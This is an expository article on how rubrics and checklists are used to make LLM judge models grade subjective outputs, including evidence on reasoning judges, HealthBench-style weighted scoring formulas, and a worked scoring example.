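# Rubrics and checklists that turn subjective evaluation into checkable criteria

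## Judge models, reasoning, and why some tasks are easier to judge

A rubric is a set of written requirements for grading a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and AI researchers now write them for judge models, language models that grade the output of other language models. A judge model either scores a single answer or picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use judge models to rank systems on benchmarks and to supply rewards in training, mostly because human grading is too slow and expensive at the scale these tasks require.

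Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* and define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. Each criterion is a requirement that an answer can meet fully, partly or not at all. They say a good rubric states its criteria in plain language, organises them, keeps each one independent of the others, and words each so that another grader could apply it and get the same result. A checklist is a rubric whose criteria are all yes/no questions. Some papers use "rubric" for a single item, but Chen and colleagues use it for the whole set, as teachers do. The alternative to a rubric is a holistic judgment, which gives the whole answer a single verdict without listing criteria.

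Suppose someone asks a model for a letter of condolence to a colleague whose father has died. A holistic judge gets the question "how good is this letter, from 1 to 10?" A checklist might replace it with four questions:

- Does the letter mention the father by name?
- Does it contain a specific memory or detail about him?
- Does it offer help that the colleague could actually accept?
- Is the tone warm without being sentimental?

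Anyone can check the first criterion by looking, but the last is nearly as subjective as the question it replaced. Much of the debate about rubrics is over how many of the important criteria are similarly subjective.

### What a judge does, and how researchers score it

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a fairly typical judge prompt in *Reasoning Is Not Free*. They told the model to judge two answers impartially, consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain its comparison, and finish with "A" or "B" in a fixed format. The prompt names some qualities but doesn't specify what counts as having them, so the verdict is still holistic.

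A reasoning judge is a judge model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and "reasoning effort" is how much it writes. Some models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 family, can turn reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare the same model in both modes. The difference in reasoning between the modes varies a lot from study to study. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) allowed either 10 tokens (word fragments), enough for a bare verdict, or 8,192. The "non-reasoning" judge of Zhang and colleagues still wrote a short explanation, so their experiment compares a little reasoning with a lot.

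To score a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with reference verdicts, or labels. On a verifiable task a procedure can supply the label, such as running the code or comparing a number. On a subjective task there is no such procedure, and the label records what people preferred. Four measures come up again and again:

- Accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the labels.
- Balanced accuracy is the accuracy within each class of label, averaged over the classes, so a judge that answers "yes" to everything gets 50 percent however common "yes" is.
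- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two graders corrected for chance: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e the share expected if each graded at random at their usual rates.
- Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − D_o / D_e, observed disagreement over the disagreement expected by chance, and it allows for any number of graders, missing grades and graded scales.

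Kappa and alpha measure how much graders agree, not whether they are correct. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, reports an alpha of 0.41 among three model judges, well above the agreement among human annotators on the same scores. The model judges graded similarly to each other but differently from the humans.

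### Where reasoning helps and where it does not

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3 judges of three sizes (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on the same pairs of answers with reasoning on and off. The pairs came from three benchmarks. JudgeBench has 620 pairs, half on college-level multiple-choice questions and half on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. RewardBench has nearly 3,000 pairs covering mathematics, code, chat and safety. RewardBench 2 adds tests of factual accuracy, precise instruction following and staying on topic.

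Reasoning raised overall accuracy at every model size, from 70.0 to 78.4 percent for the smallest judge, from 82.0 to 86.5 percent for the middle one, and from 82.2 to 87.9 percent for the largest. It used about six times as many tokens for the two larger judges and about nineteen times as many for the smallest. Relative to the extra tokens, the gains were largest in mathematics and code. They were small on safety and knowledge, and in some cases reasoning made the judge worse.

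Another of their results supports that last point. They trained a router, a small network that turns reasoning on or off for each pair. With a reasoning and a non-reasoning model from the Llama family, reasoning on every pair scored 79.9 percent, while the router scored 80.9 percent with about 30 percent fewer tokens. The router can only score higher if the non-reasoning model correctly judges some pairs that the reasoning model gets wrong.

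Zhang and colleagues read through individual cases and found three patterns.

Reasoning helped where the judge had to verify something. One math problem depended on how many times 7 divides 50!. The non-reasoning judge picked the answer with the more detailed explanation, although it miscounted the contribution of 49. The reasoning judge calculated ⌊50/7⌋ + ⌊50/49⌋ = 7 + 1 = 8 and picked the other answer.

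Judges didn't need reasoning when the better answer was obvious. In one example, two replies explained why Mars looks red, one citing iron oxide and the other copper oxide. The judge correctly chose the iron oxide reply both with and without reasoning.

Reasoning hurt the judgment on a question about testing a patient's vibration sense with a tuning fork. The quick judge chose correctly, partly because the better answer was more detailed. The reasoning judge compared the merits of 128 Hz and 256 Hz forks, decided that a different option was correct, and chose wrongly. Zhang and colleagues say that in cases like this, reasoning broadens the evaluation to include irrelevant considerations. A simpler explanation here is that the judge had the medical fact wrong and could not correct it by thinking longer.

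The tuning-fork question has a right answer, as do the other knowledge questions in JudgeBench. The domains in which Zhang and colleagues found little gain from reasoning are mostly not matters of taste, so their data don't fully support the claim that reasoning helps on verifiable tasks and fails on subjective ones.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same comparison on RewardBench alone, with figures by category. Judges saw each pair in both orders, so favouring the first answer gave them no advantage. The "Reasoning" category consists of mathematics and code.

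| Category | Qwen3-0.6B, off → on | Qwen3-1.7B, off → on | Qwen3-4B, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 44.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 → 48.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 84.2 → 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 51.5 → 70.3 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

As expected, reasoning adds about 20 points on mathematics and code at every judge size and almost nothing on safety. But for the 4-billion-parameter judge, it adds almost as much on Chat Hard as on mathematics and code. Part of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, where one reply follows the instruction and the other looks more polished but does not, so those pairs often contain something definite to check. Reasoning barely helped the smallest judge on Chat Hard, presumably because that judge could not do the checking.

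None of this tests taste, but *Beyond Correctness* (2025) comes closer. Its benchmark has 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. Annotators and filters removed pairs that differed much in grammar, factual accuracy or length, leaving differences in creativity, style and emotional effect. Fourteen language models, used as judges without special training, averaged 53.9 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. The paper reports no advantage for the reasoning models among them. That comparison is weaker than it sounds because it uses different models instead of switching reasoning on and off in one, and because the "standard" group includes DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which also reason before they answer.

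Some evidence does not fit the pattern. Laddha and colleagues tested small judges on mathematics with the correct answer supplied in the prompt, and for 8 of the 13 judges that could run in both modes, the 10-token verdict beat the long one with reasoning. On general tasks, reasoning won for 8 of 13. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, Qwen3-4B went from 71.4 to 94.6 percent with reasoning. Mathematics is still verifiable when the answer is supplied, but most of the work is gone because the judge only has to match one number against another.

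Laddha and colleagues also had the judges score summaries and conversations. On conversations, scores from Phi-4-Reasoning, a reasoning model from Microsoft, matched those of larger models much better than plain Phi-4's did (rank correlation of 0.57 against 0.21). On summaries, plain Phi-4 matched human scores slightly better (0.52 against 0.48). The conversation result may only mean that reasoning brings a judge's scores closer to those of other models.

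How much reasoning helps depends on the judge as well as the task. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs at two levels of reasoning effort. Using roughly four times as much reasoning quadrupled the cost but left its agreement with the reference grades unchanged at 0.840. Agreement for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 0.72 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.84 at its highest. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), weaker judges became much less consistent on hard comparisons without a written explanation, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. If extra reasoning makes no difference, it may be because a strong judge was already doing the check without writing much down.

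### The verifiability explanation and two rivals

According to the verifiability explanation, reasoning helps judges on some tasks because those tasks contain something to check. Reasoning lets the judge carry out the steps of the check, as with the factorial. When there are no steps to carry out, the extra text doesn't help and may make the judgment worse.

The gain from reasoning, G, is a judge's accuracy with reasoning minus its accuracy without. One way to test the verifiability explanation is to take a subjective task on which G is near zero and add explicit criteria in both modes, keeping the same judge, answers and labels. If the explanation is right, G should rise. Higher accuracy alone isn't enough, because a rubric could improve both modes equally and leave G unchanged. On safety, for example, Jayarao and colleagues found that a rubric without reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy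 from 84.2 to 95.3 percent, while reasoning without a rubric reached 87.7 percent. This shows that the rubric helped, but it compares the rubric with reasoning, while the prediction is about the two combined.

The result of Laddha and colleagues limits the prediction. Some criteria are so easy to check that they need no reasoning. "Does the letter mention the father by name?" is probably one of them, as is matching a number. Reasoning should therefore help most with criteria that are checkable but take some work, such as whether a long letter contradicts itself about when the two men met. If the verifiability explanation ignores this, any rubric made of trivial questions will seem to refute it.

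A rival explanation is that the difference comes from the judge's training. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers of current open models typically train reasoning on verifiable problems and do not optimise it for judging. Reasoning models may be better judges of mathematics and code just because they were trained on mathematics and code. If so, a criterion about tone should not help them much, however explicit it is, and G should rise only for criteria that resemble the training problems. The evidence is mixed. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports that reasoning evaluators also help in choosing among answers to economics, engineering and law questions. Law, at least, is very different from code, though these questions do have right answers. *Beyond Correctness*, however, includes a model trained specifically to reason about preferences,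 RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 81.8 percent on the English pairs, where general-purpose judges did very badly. This suggests that training makes the difference, but two other models from the same series scored between 50 and 63 percent, so training a model to reason about preferences does not reliably produce such a high score.

The other rival explanation is that noisy labels hide improvements in the judge. Suppose a fraction e of people's preference labels on a subjective task is flipped at random and a judge's true accuracy is a. Its measured accuracy is then a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e, so a true gain of Δ is measured as (1 − 2e)Δ. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, a 10-point gain is measured as 6 points, and if half are flipped, it is measured as zero. On this view, explicit criteria should raise G only where they produce cleaner labels. Asking people about tone would not help if they disagree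 about tone as much as they disagreed about the letter.

Criteria can produce cleaner labels in individual cases. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people split 3 to 4 over which of two replies was better, but all seven agreed that one was warmer and the other more direct. They saw the same differences but weighed them differently, so no judge, with or without reasoning, can match more than four of them on overall preference. Naming a criterion still does not remove the difference between kinds of task. In *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators compared answers to questions about images one criterion at a time, and they agreed less on open-ended tasks (a kappa of 0.718) than on verifiable ones (0.805).

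Noise is unlikely to be the full explanation, though. If one model can reach 81.8 percent on the English pairs of *Beyond Correctness*, at most about 18 percent of those labels can be random flips. Even with that much noise, a gain of 19 points, the size Jayarao and colleagues found for mathematics and code, would measure as 12. Cleaner labels also would not fix a judge that gives nearly the same verdict every time. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people preferred stories by reasoning models 55.2 percent of the time, with wide differences from reader to reader, while the model judge preferred them in 59 of 60 pairs.

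## How rubric and checklist grading works

Whoever adds explicit criteria to a subjective task has to decide where the criteria come from, what form they take, how the judge applies them, and how to combine the judge's verdicts into one score. Each decision can change which of two answers wins, even with the same judge and the same answers.

### From one scoring guide to a rubric for each prompt

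Early judge prompts were the same for every question. AlpacaFarm's, from 2023, asked the judge to pick the reply that people would generally prefer. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) argued in *Prometheus* that preferences depend on what the reply is for, and they trained an open judge model to grade against any rubric the user supplied. Each of their rubrics covered one quality, such as whether a message is formal enough to send to a boss, and described what earns each score from 1 to 5. They wrote 50 rubrics by hand, then had GPT-4 expand these to 1,000 and write 20 instructions to suit each one. Two benchmarks from 2024 started from the prompt instead. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) split each instruction into yes/no questions in *InFoBench*, and Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) wrote a separate checklist for each of 1,024 requests from real users in *WildBench*. Kim, Suk and colleagues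 (2025) gave each of the 765 test items in *The BiGGen Bench* its own 1-to-5 rubric. One mathematics item, for example, is graded on whether the explanation keeps substituting variables to reduce the value 560, a criterion that would make no sense for any other item.

It's less clear how much the instance-specific criteria improved the grading. *SPRI* (2025) reports that, in the BiGGen Bench results, judges were significantly more accurate with these rubrics than with general or domain-wide criteria. Lin and colleagues made a more direct comparison by removing the checklists from WildBench's prompt. The correlation between WildBench's scores for different models and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies, fell from 0.925 to 0.905. The difference is small, but it concerns the ranking of whole models, so the checklists could have helped or hurt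 many individual verdicts without changing the correlation much.

### Where the criteria come from

Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, a software library that implements ten published pipelines for checklist grading, sort the ways of generating criteria into five types:

| Method | What the model works from | One checklist for |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The prompt, sometimes with a reference answer | Each prompt |
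| Contrastive | Better and worse answers to the prompt | Each prompt |
| Deductive | Dimensions of quality that experts have defined | The whole dataset |
| Inductive | Reviewers' comments and other feedback | The whole dataset |
| Interactive | Records of people and models thinking aloud while they grade | The whole dataset |

In the simplest method, the direct one, a model reads the prompt and lists what a good answer would have to do. TICK, one of the built-in pipelines, works this way. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus generated WildBench's checklists, which people then reviewed, and most of the questions restate the request. For example, one user wanted a "beautiful and poetic" essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with plenty of data and some references to ancient Indian history. The checklist includes questions about the word count, the Indian references, and whether the language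 is beautiful and poetic. That last question is as subjective as the one about tone in the condolence-letter checklist.

For InFoBench, Qin and colleagues had one subject expert write each instruction and its questions and a second expert check them. The two continued until they agreed that the instruction was natural and that each requirement was clear and covered one thing. The benchmark has 500 instructions and 2,250 questions. Half of the instructions are fairly simple and have 2.7 questions each on average, while the harder half have 6.3. A typical hard instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each opening with the customer's number, and then a two-sentence summary of all ten. It has eight questions, nearly all easy to check. An instruction from the easy half asks for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and one of its three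 questions is whether the questionnaire would be helpful. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that graders will struggle to agree on what "helpful" means.

They also acknowledge that their questions cover only what the instruction explicitly asks for, and leave out truthfulness and harmlessness. This is a serious limitation for advice, because people who need advice often don't know what to ask for. Someone who reports a headache and a stiff neck may not think to ask for a warning about meningitis.

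HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, relies on experts to fill this gap. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public reimplementation, 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries wrote a separate rubric for each of 5,000 realistic health conversations, with more than 48,000 criteria in all. Completeness accounts for 39 percent of the criteria, accuracy for 33, awareness of context for 16, quality of communication for 8 and following the user's instructions for only 4. So most of a HealthBench rubric consists of medical knowledge that isn't in the prompt.

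HealthBench combines criteria that physicians wrote for a single conversation with 34 shared consensus criteria, which describe behaviours that physicians strongly agreed on. One or more of the consensus criteria appear in 3,671 of the conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, has a similar mix. Each case has exactly 30 yes/no criteria, some written by physicians for that case and others drawn from a bank of 73 shared criteria on matters such as safety and communication. Simple cases use more of the shared criteria, and complex cases use more of the case-specific ones. For HealthBench Professional, an April 2026 version built on clinicians' own chats, at least three physicians adjudicated every example over three rounds of review, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). All this physician labour is expensive, which is the main reason people want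 models to write the criteria.

A reference answer is a cheaper source of expertise. The model takes the prompt and a good answer, and turns the answer's contents into questions. The checklist may then require things that just happen to be in that answer, so a different but equally good answer loses points. In Prometheus, Kim and colleagues instead gave the judge the reference answer along with the rubric, so it could compare the answer being graded with the reference without having to solve the task itself.

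In the contrastive method, a model compares several answers of different quality, usually from weaker models, and identifies what the better ones have that the worse ones lack. It can also compare pairs in which people have already chosen a winner. This steers the model away from criteria that every answer meets, which are useless for ranking. For example, "Is the reply in English?" may be a valid requirement, but it doesn't help rank two English replies.

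The other three methods in the table produce one checklist for the whole dataset. In CheckEval, for example, experts name general dimensions such as coherence and fluency, and a model breaks each into specific questions. Developers often refine the checklist before using it. AutoChecklist has tools that merge questions with the same meaning, filter out ones that are too general or too specific, test whether a model can apply each question, and search for a short list that is still sufficient.

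Zhou and Tan ran two small comparisons of the methods. In the first, GPT-5 mini wrote checklists for 100 pairs of answers from RewardBench, and GPT-5 graded the answers. With direct checklists, the answer that people preferred scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. With contrastive checklists, the figures were 70, 16 and 14. In the second, they graded 100 replies by authors to peer reviews from a machine learning conference, using four methods of writing checklists. For all four, the correlation between the checklist score and the reviewer's rating was between 0.19 and 0.27. Neither comparison is large enough to show which method is best, and in the second, all four methods predicted the rating poorly, with only small differences between them.

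### The form of a criterion

A yes/no criterion gives no partial credit. Under InFoBench's rules, if one of the ten hotel reviews runs to two sentences, the answer to "Is each review just one sentence long?" is no, just as it would be if all ten did. This makes the judge's task clear but discards information about how badly the response failed.

Graded criteria keep some of that information. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, allows yes/no criteria, ordered levels and unordered categories in the same rubric. The rubric's writer assigns each level or category a value between 0 and 1. A criterion about warmth might have the levels "cold", "polite" and "warm", worth 0, 0.5 and 1. Categories suit qualities where both extremes are bad. For length, "too short" and "too long" can both be worth 0 and "about right" worth 1.

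To test the framework, Rao and Callison-Burch created 100 artificial chatbot conversations with reference labels for six criteria and had Gemini 3 Flash grade them. Its grades matched the labels 87 percent of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion. On the four graded criteria (satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity), its grades matched exactly in only 38 to 58 percent of cases but were within one level in 85 to 93 percent. On the length criterion, it identified 70 percent of the answers that were too short but only 14 percent of those that were too long.

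This doesn't establish that yes/no criteria are more reliable, because judges with two options match by luck more often than judges with five, and factual accuracy differs from naturalness in more than its scale. After correction for chance, naturalness had the highest agreement, with a kappa of 0.72 against 0.64 for factual accuracy, though the naturalness figure gives credit for near misses, which a yes/no scale doesn't have. Isolating the effect of the scale would require grading the same quality both ways.

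Criteria can also subtract points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) uses HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results. In its examples, an answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. About 30 percent of the criteria in the rubrics it uses are negative.

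Because the warfarin criterion is negative, a blank page earns nothing from it. If the criterion were reworded as "does not recommend a double dose" and awarded 8 points, a blank page would earn all 8, and so would an answer that never mentions dosing. The label "met" is slightly confusing for a negative criterion, because it means that the answer did the bad thing.

Negative criteria also make it easy to count one fault twice. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) shows a rubric for a case where a clinician's patient with haemophilia keeps bleeding into a joint while his blood pressure drops. An answer gains 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, and loses 10 for failing to direct them to emergency help. An answer that never mentions emergency help therefore scores 20 points lower than one that opens with it.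 The physicians may well have wanted that, given what is at stake, but neither criterion alone shows the 20-point difference.

Autorubric lets the judge report that it can't tell whether an answer meets a criterion. The user chooses in advance whether such a criterion drops out of the score, counts as zero, gets partial credit or counts as a failure.

### One criterion at a time, or all at once

In per-criterion grading, the judge receives the prompt, the answer and one criterion, and returns one verdict. HealthBench works this way and requires 10 to 20 judge calls per conversation, according to Inspect Evals. In whole-rubric grading, the judge receives all the criteria in one call. WildBench does this, and AutoChecklist supports both methods.

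Grading each criterion in a separate call is meant to keep the judge's verdict on one criterion from influencing its verdict on another. A judge that has just decided an answer is inaccurate may also mark down its tone, an error known in human grading as the halo effect. Rao and Callison-Burch make separate calls the default in Autorubric for this reason. Separate calls also make it possible to measure the judge's reliability on each criterion and to drop or reword criteria it can't apply.

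To estimate the cost of grading, let L be the number of tokens in the prompt and answer together, c the number in one criterion, and M the number of criteria. The judge reads M × (L + c) tokens if each criterion gets a separate call, and L + M × c if a single call covers them all. If L is 1,500, c is 40 and M is 12, that is 18,480 tokens against 1,980, or about nine times as many. Caching narrows the difference in price because the provider can store the repeated part and charge less for it. The judge should write about the same amount in both modes if it gives a similar explanation for each criterion. A panel of N judges costs N times as much.

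Agnoli and colleagues needed 41,180 verdicts from GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 usable AI Overviews. Lin and colleagues report that scoring one model on WildBench took ten minutes and about $5, with one call for each of its 1,024 answers. WildBench's other grading method, which compares the model's answers with those of three baseline models, cost three to four times as much.

InFoBench gave GPT-4 the questions one after another in a single conversation, so the judge answered them separately but could see its earlier answers. This saves little reading and doesn't fully prevent one verdict from influencing the next. Grading five models' answers to 50 instructions cost $1,416 and took 24 hours of work with three experts, $187.50 and 36 hours with crowd workers, and $19.40 and one hour with GPT-4. GPT-4 matched the experts' majority verdict on 89 percent of the questions, compared with 84 percent for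 the crowd workers. The prices are from 2024 and the judge is an old model, but the cost gap between experts and models has hardly narrowed since.

Switching to a cheaper judge can change rubric scores even when the criteria and weights stay the same, so a score is hard to interpret unless the judge is named. Rao and Callison-Burch graded reports from three AI research assistants on 65 questions, using 931 criteria and two judges, for a total of 5,586 verdicts. Gemini 3 Flash cost five to six times less than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both ranked the three systems in the same order. But Gemini gave OpenAI's system a score of 0.771, while Claude gave it 0.620. Inspect Evals reports a similar discrepancy for HealthBench. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, GPT-4o scored 0.32, the same as OpenAI had published, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22 instead of 0.16.

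### From verdicts to a score

The simplest score for one answer is the pass rate, the number of criteria it meets divided by the number of criteria. If criterion j has a weight w_j, and z_j is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it does not, the weighted version is:

score = Σ_j w_j z_j / Σ_j w_j

A benchmark also has to combine scores across prompts. Qin and colleagues call InFoBench's measure the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR), and it is the share of all requirements in the benchmark that a model meets:

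DRFR = Σ_i,j r_ij / Σ_i m_i

Here r_ij is 1 if the answer to instruction i meets requirement j and 0 otherwise, and m_i is the number of requirements in instruction i. The formula pools all requirements, so an instruction with eight requirements counts four times as much as one with two. If a model meets both requirements of a short instruction and four of the eight in a long one, its DRFR is 6/10, or 0.60, while the average of its two pass rates is (1.0 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75.

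Pooling requirements across instructions affects InFoBench's rankings because the harder half of the instructions has 69 percent of the requirements. Claude 2.1 met 82.9 percent of the requirements in the easy half and 87.9 percent in the hard half, for an overall score (DRFR) of 86.4. Llama 2 70B met 89.6 and 82.1 percent, for a DRFR of 84.4. If the two halves counted equally, Llama would lead by 85.9 to 85.4. It isn't obvious which method is right. Pooling suits someone who wants to know what share of requirements a model meets, but averaging is better for measuring how well it serves users, since each user sends one instruction.

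Qin and colleagues also had three experts grade the same answers in two ways, once with the questions and once with a single mark from 1 to 5. When they used the questions, the experts agreed more often about which of two models had done better (a kappa of 0.53, against 0.28 with the single mark).

DRFR treats "Is the generated text a questionnaire?" and "Is it helpful?" as equally important. *TOWER* (2024) tries to fix this by having GPT-4-Turbo estimate how important each of InFoBench's questions is, in one variant by arranging them in a tree. In HealthBench the weights are part of the rubric. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the official calculation. Each criterion has a weight w_ij between −10 and 10, excluding zero, and z_ij is 1 if the judge finds that the answer to conversation i meets criterion j. The score for the conversation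 is:

s_i = Σ_j w_ij z_ij / Σ_j max(w_ij, 0)

The numerator includes the penalties but the denominator contains only the positive points, so a perfect answer scores 1 and a bad one can score below zero. The benchmark score is the mean of s_i over all conversations, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, so a negative mean becomes 0. Unlike DRFR, this score weights every conversation equally, however many criteria it has.

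The answer about the haemophilia patient shows how a score can be negative. It scored 0 of 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help, which it didn't do, and received a 10-point penalty for the omission. It scored 7 of 7 for mentioning fluids and 0 of 8 for the dose of clotting factor, because it gave no specific dose. Its total is −3 out of a possible 25, so s_i is −0.12.

Ravichandran and colleagues would record a negative score as zero, because their pseudocode clips each answer's score before taking the average. This can raise the mean but never lower it. A model that scores −0.5 on one conversation and 0.7 on another averages 0.10 under the official method and 0.35 under theirs. They work for Synduct, the company that makes the medical assistant they tested, and they compare its score of 0.68 on HealthBench's hardest 1,000 conversations with a published score of 0.46 for GPT-5.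 If the 0.68 follows their pseudocode, the two numbers are not strictly comparable, and negative scores are most likely on hard conversations. Clipping seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, since an assistant that averages 0.68 can't have very many answers below zero.

Rao and Callison-Burch also clip each answer's score in Autorubric. Their formula otherwise matches HealthBench's, but adds a case for rubrics with only penalties, where the denominator above would be zero. The score then starts at 1 and falls in proportion to the penalties the answer incurs.

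Weights can be inferred from past grading instead of estimated directly by a person. For a set of chemistry exam answers, Rao and Callison-Burch had the teaching assistants' total marks and their verdicts on each criterion, but not the points each criterion was worth. They used regression to find the weights that best reproduced the totals. These weights were close to whole numbers and, for three of the four questions, explained at least 98.5 percent of the variation in the marks. This method works well when graders added up points, but people's overall preferences between two pieces of advice may not come from such a sum.

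Some methods let the judge choose the overall score instead of calculating it from the checklist verdicts. In WildBench, the judge reads the whole checklist, describes the answer's strengths and weaknesses, and then picks a score from 1 to 10. Lin and colleagues subtract 5 from that score and double the result, so that a barely acceptable answer gets zero. The judge decides how much each question counts, and this can vary from answer to answer. This is more flexible than fixed weights, because the judge can take into account a failure that makes the rest of the checklist irrelevant. But nobody can recalculate the score from the verdicts, because the final step is again a holistic judgment.

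A single total can also hide differences between types of criteria. The AI Overviews that Agnoli and colleagues graded earned 38.2 percent of the available points overall, but 54.2 percent for accuracy and 21.6 percent for completeness. The total may be low partly because physicians wrote the rubric for full answers to patients, while the average Overview was under 300 words long.

### A worked example

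Suppose a user writes, "My brother wants to borrow £8,000 to start a food truck. I have £10,000 saved. Should I lend it to him?" Someone has written six criteria for this prompt, using HealthBench's point system. Answer A is short and a bit blunt. Answer B is warm and detailed, with many practical suggestions, but it never mentions the user's savings and says their brother will certainly repay them.

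| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that an unpaid loan would leave the user with only £2,000 | +9 | Met | Not met |
| Suggests putting the repayment terms in writing | +4 | Met | Met |
| Suggests asking to see the brother's costs and plans | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Mentions lending a smaller amount | +2 | Not met | Met |
| Acknowledges that refusing a brother is hard | +2 | Not met | Met |
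| Assures the user that the brother will repay | −5 | Not met | Met |

The positive points add up to 20. Answer A scores (9 + 4)/20 = 0.65, and Answer B scores (4 + 3 + 2 + 2 − 5)/20 = 0.30. Answer A's much higher score seems right if the warning is the most important thing to tell this person.

Now suppose the judge wrongly decides that "that's most of your cushion gone" in Answer A doesn't count as the warning because it gives no figure. Answer A falls to 4/20 = 0.20 and loses. Answer A also loses if the judge wrongly credits Answer B with the warning, which raises B to 15/20 = 0.75. No other single mistake changes the winner, because the answers are 7 points apart and every other criterion is worth 5 points or less.

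On the chemistry answers, Gemini 3 Flash gave the right verdict about 80 percent of the time. If a judge is that accurate about the warning, and its errors on the two answers are independent, it gets both verdicts right 64 percent of the time. Any error on this criterion makes B the winner, so the judge picks the wrong answer in the other 36 percent of cases, even if it makes no other mistakes. Taking the majority verdict of three such judges on each answer would reduce this to about 20 percent, but only if the judges' errors were independent of each other. It would also cost three times as much.

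Equal weights change the winner even if the judge makes no mistakes. If each good criterion adds 1 point and the bad one subtracts 1, Answer A scores 2/5 = 0.40 and Answer B scores (4 − 1)/5 = 0.60. A plain checklist, with the last item reworded as "Does the answer avoid assuring the user that the brother will repay?", gives 3/6 = 0.50 and 4/6 = 0.67. In both versions, B's three minor suggestions count for more than the one warning the user most needed.

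The exact weight of the warning matters much less. With the other weights in the table unchanged, Answer A wins as long as the warning is worth more than 2 points, so two people who valued it at 5 and at 10 would still agree on the winner. But a higher weight doesn't help if the judge misses the warning in Answer A, because that criterion then adds no points and B wins 6 to 4.

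## The case that explicit criteria make subjective quality checkable

Without a rubric, a judge asked to rate the condolence letter from 1 to 10 has no definition of the difference between a 6 and a 7. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, describes broad dimensions of quality as having "no fixed referent", so different judges interpret them differently. A single judge can also give the same answer different ratings. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each answer ten times, and even the most stable ones gave their own most common rating only 70 to 80 percent of the time.

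The proposed remedy is to ask narrower questions:

1. "How good is this letter?" has no determinate answer, because the question leaves open what counts as good.
2. Narrower questions about the same letter often do have one. Either it mentions something specific about the father or it doesn't.
3. A judge can back up its answer to a narrow question by pointing to a passage, and anyone who doubts the answer can read that passage.
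4. Reasoning now has a job to do, which is to search the letter for the passage and compare it with the criterion.
5. Added together, the verdicts track the quality that the vague question was asking about.

Zhou and Tan describe checklists as breaking quality into "individually verifiable criteria". *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) had several judges score 500 samples of a model's reasoning against the same checklists and found their scores generally consistent. Its explanation is that judges only have to check explicit criteria, not form an unconstrained preference. *OpenBioRQ* reports that replacing free-form scores with a fixed checklist for each question raised the correlation between judge models from 0.35 to 0.82.

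These results measure agreement between models, but judges can also agree when they share a bad checklist. Evidence for the last step of the argument would have to show that the scores move closer to those people give.

### Writing the questions: TICK and CheckEval

*TICKing All the Boxes* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2024) introduced TICK, which uses the direct method, without a reference answer. Each checklist has two to eight questions, and the score is the share of them that the response passes. Cook and colleagues report that such checklists made judges' ratings correlate better with people's, but other groups' tests have had more mixed results.

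Zhou and Tan tested direct checklists from TICK on RewardBench, with GPT-5 as the judge. Using the checklists, GPT-5 agreed with human preferences 82.5 percent of the time, counting each tie as half a success. In an experiment by Jayarao and colleagues, the much smaller Qwen3-4B beat that score in three of the benchmark's four categories, using reasoning but no checklist. Qwen3-4B had the easier task of comparing two answers side by side, but these results provide no evidence that the checklist helped.

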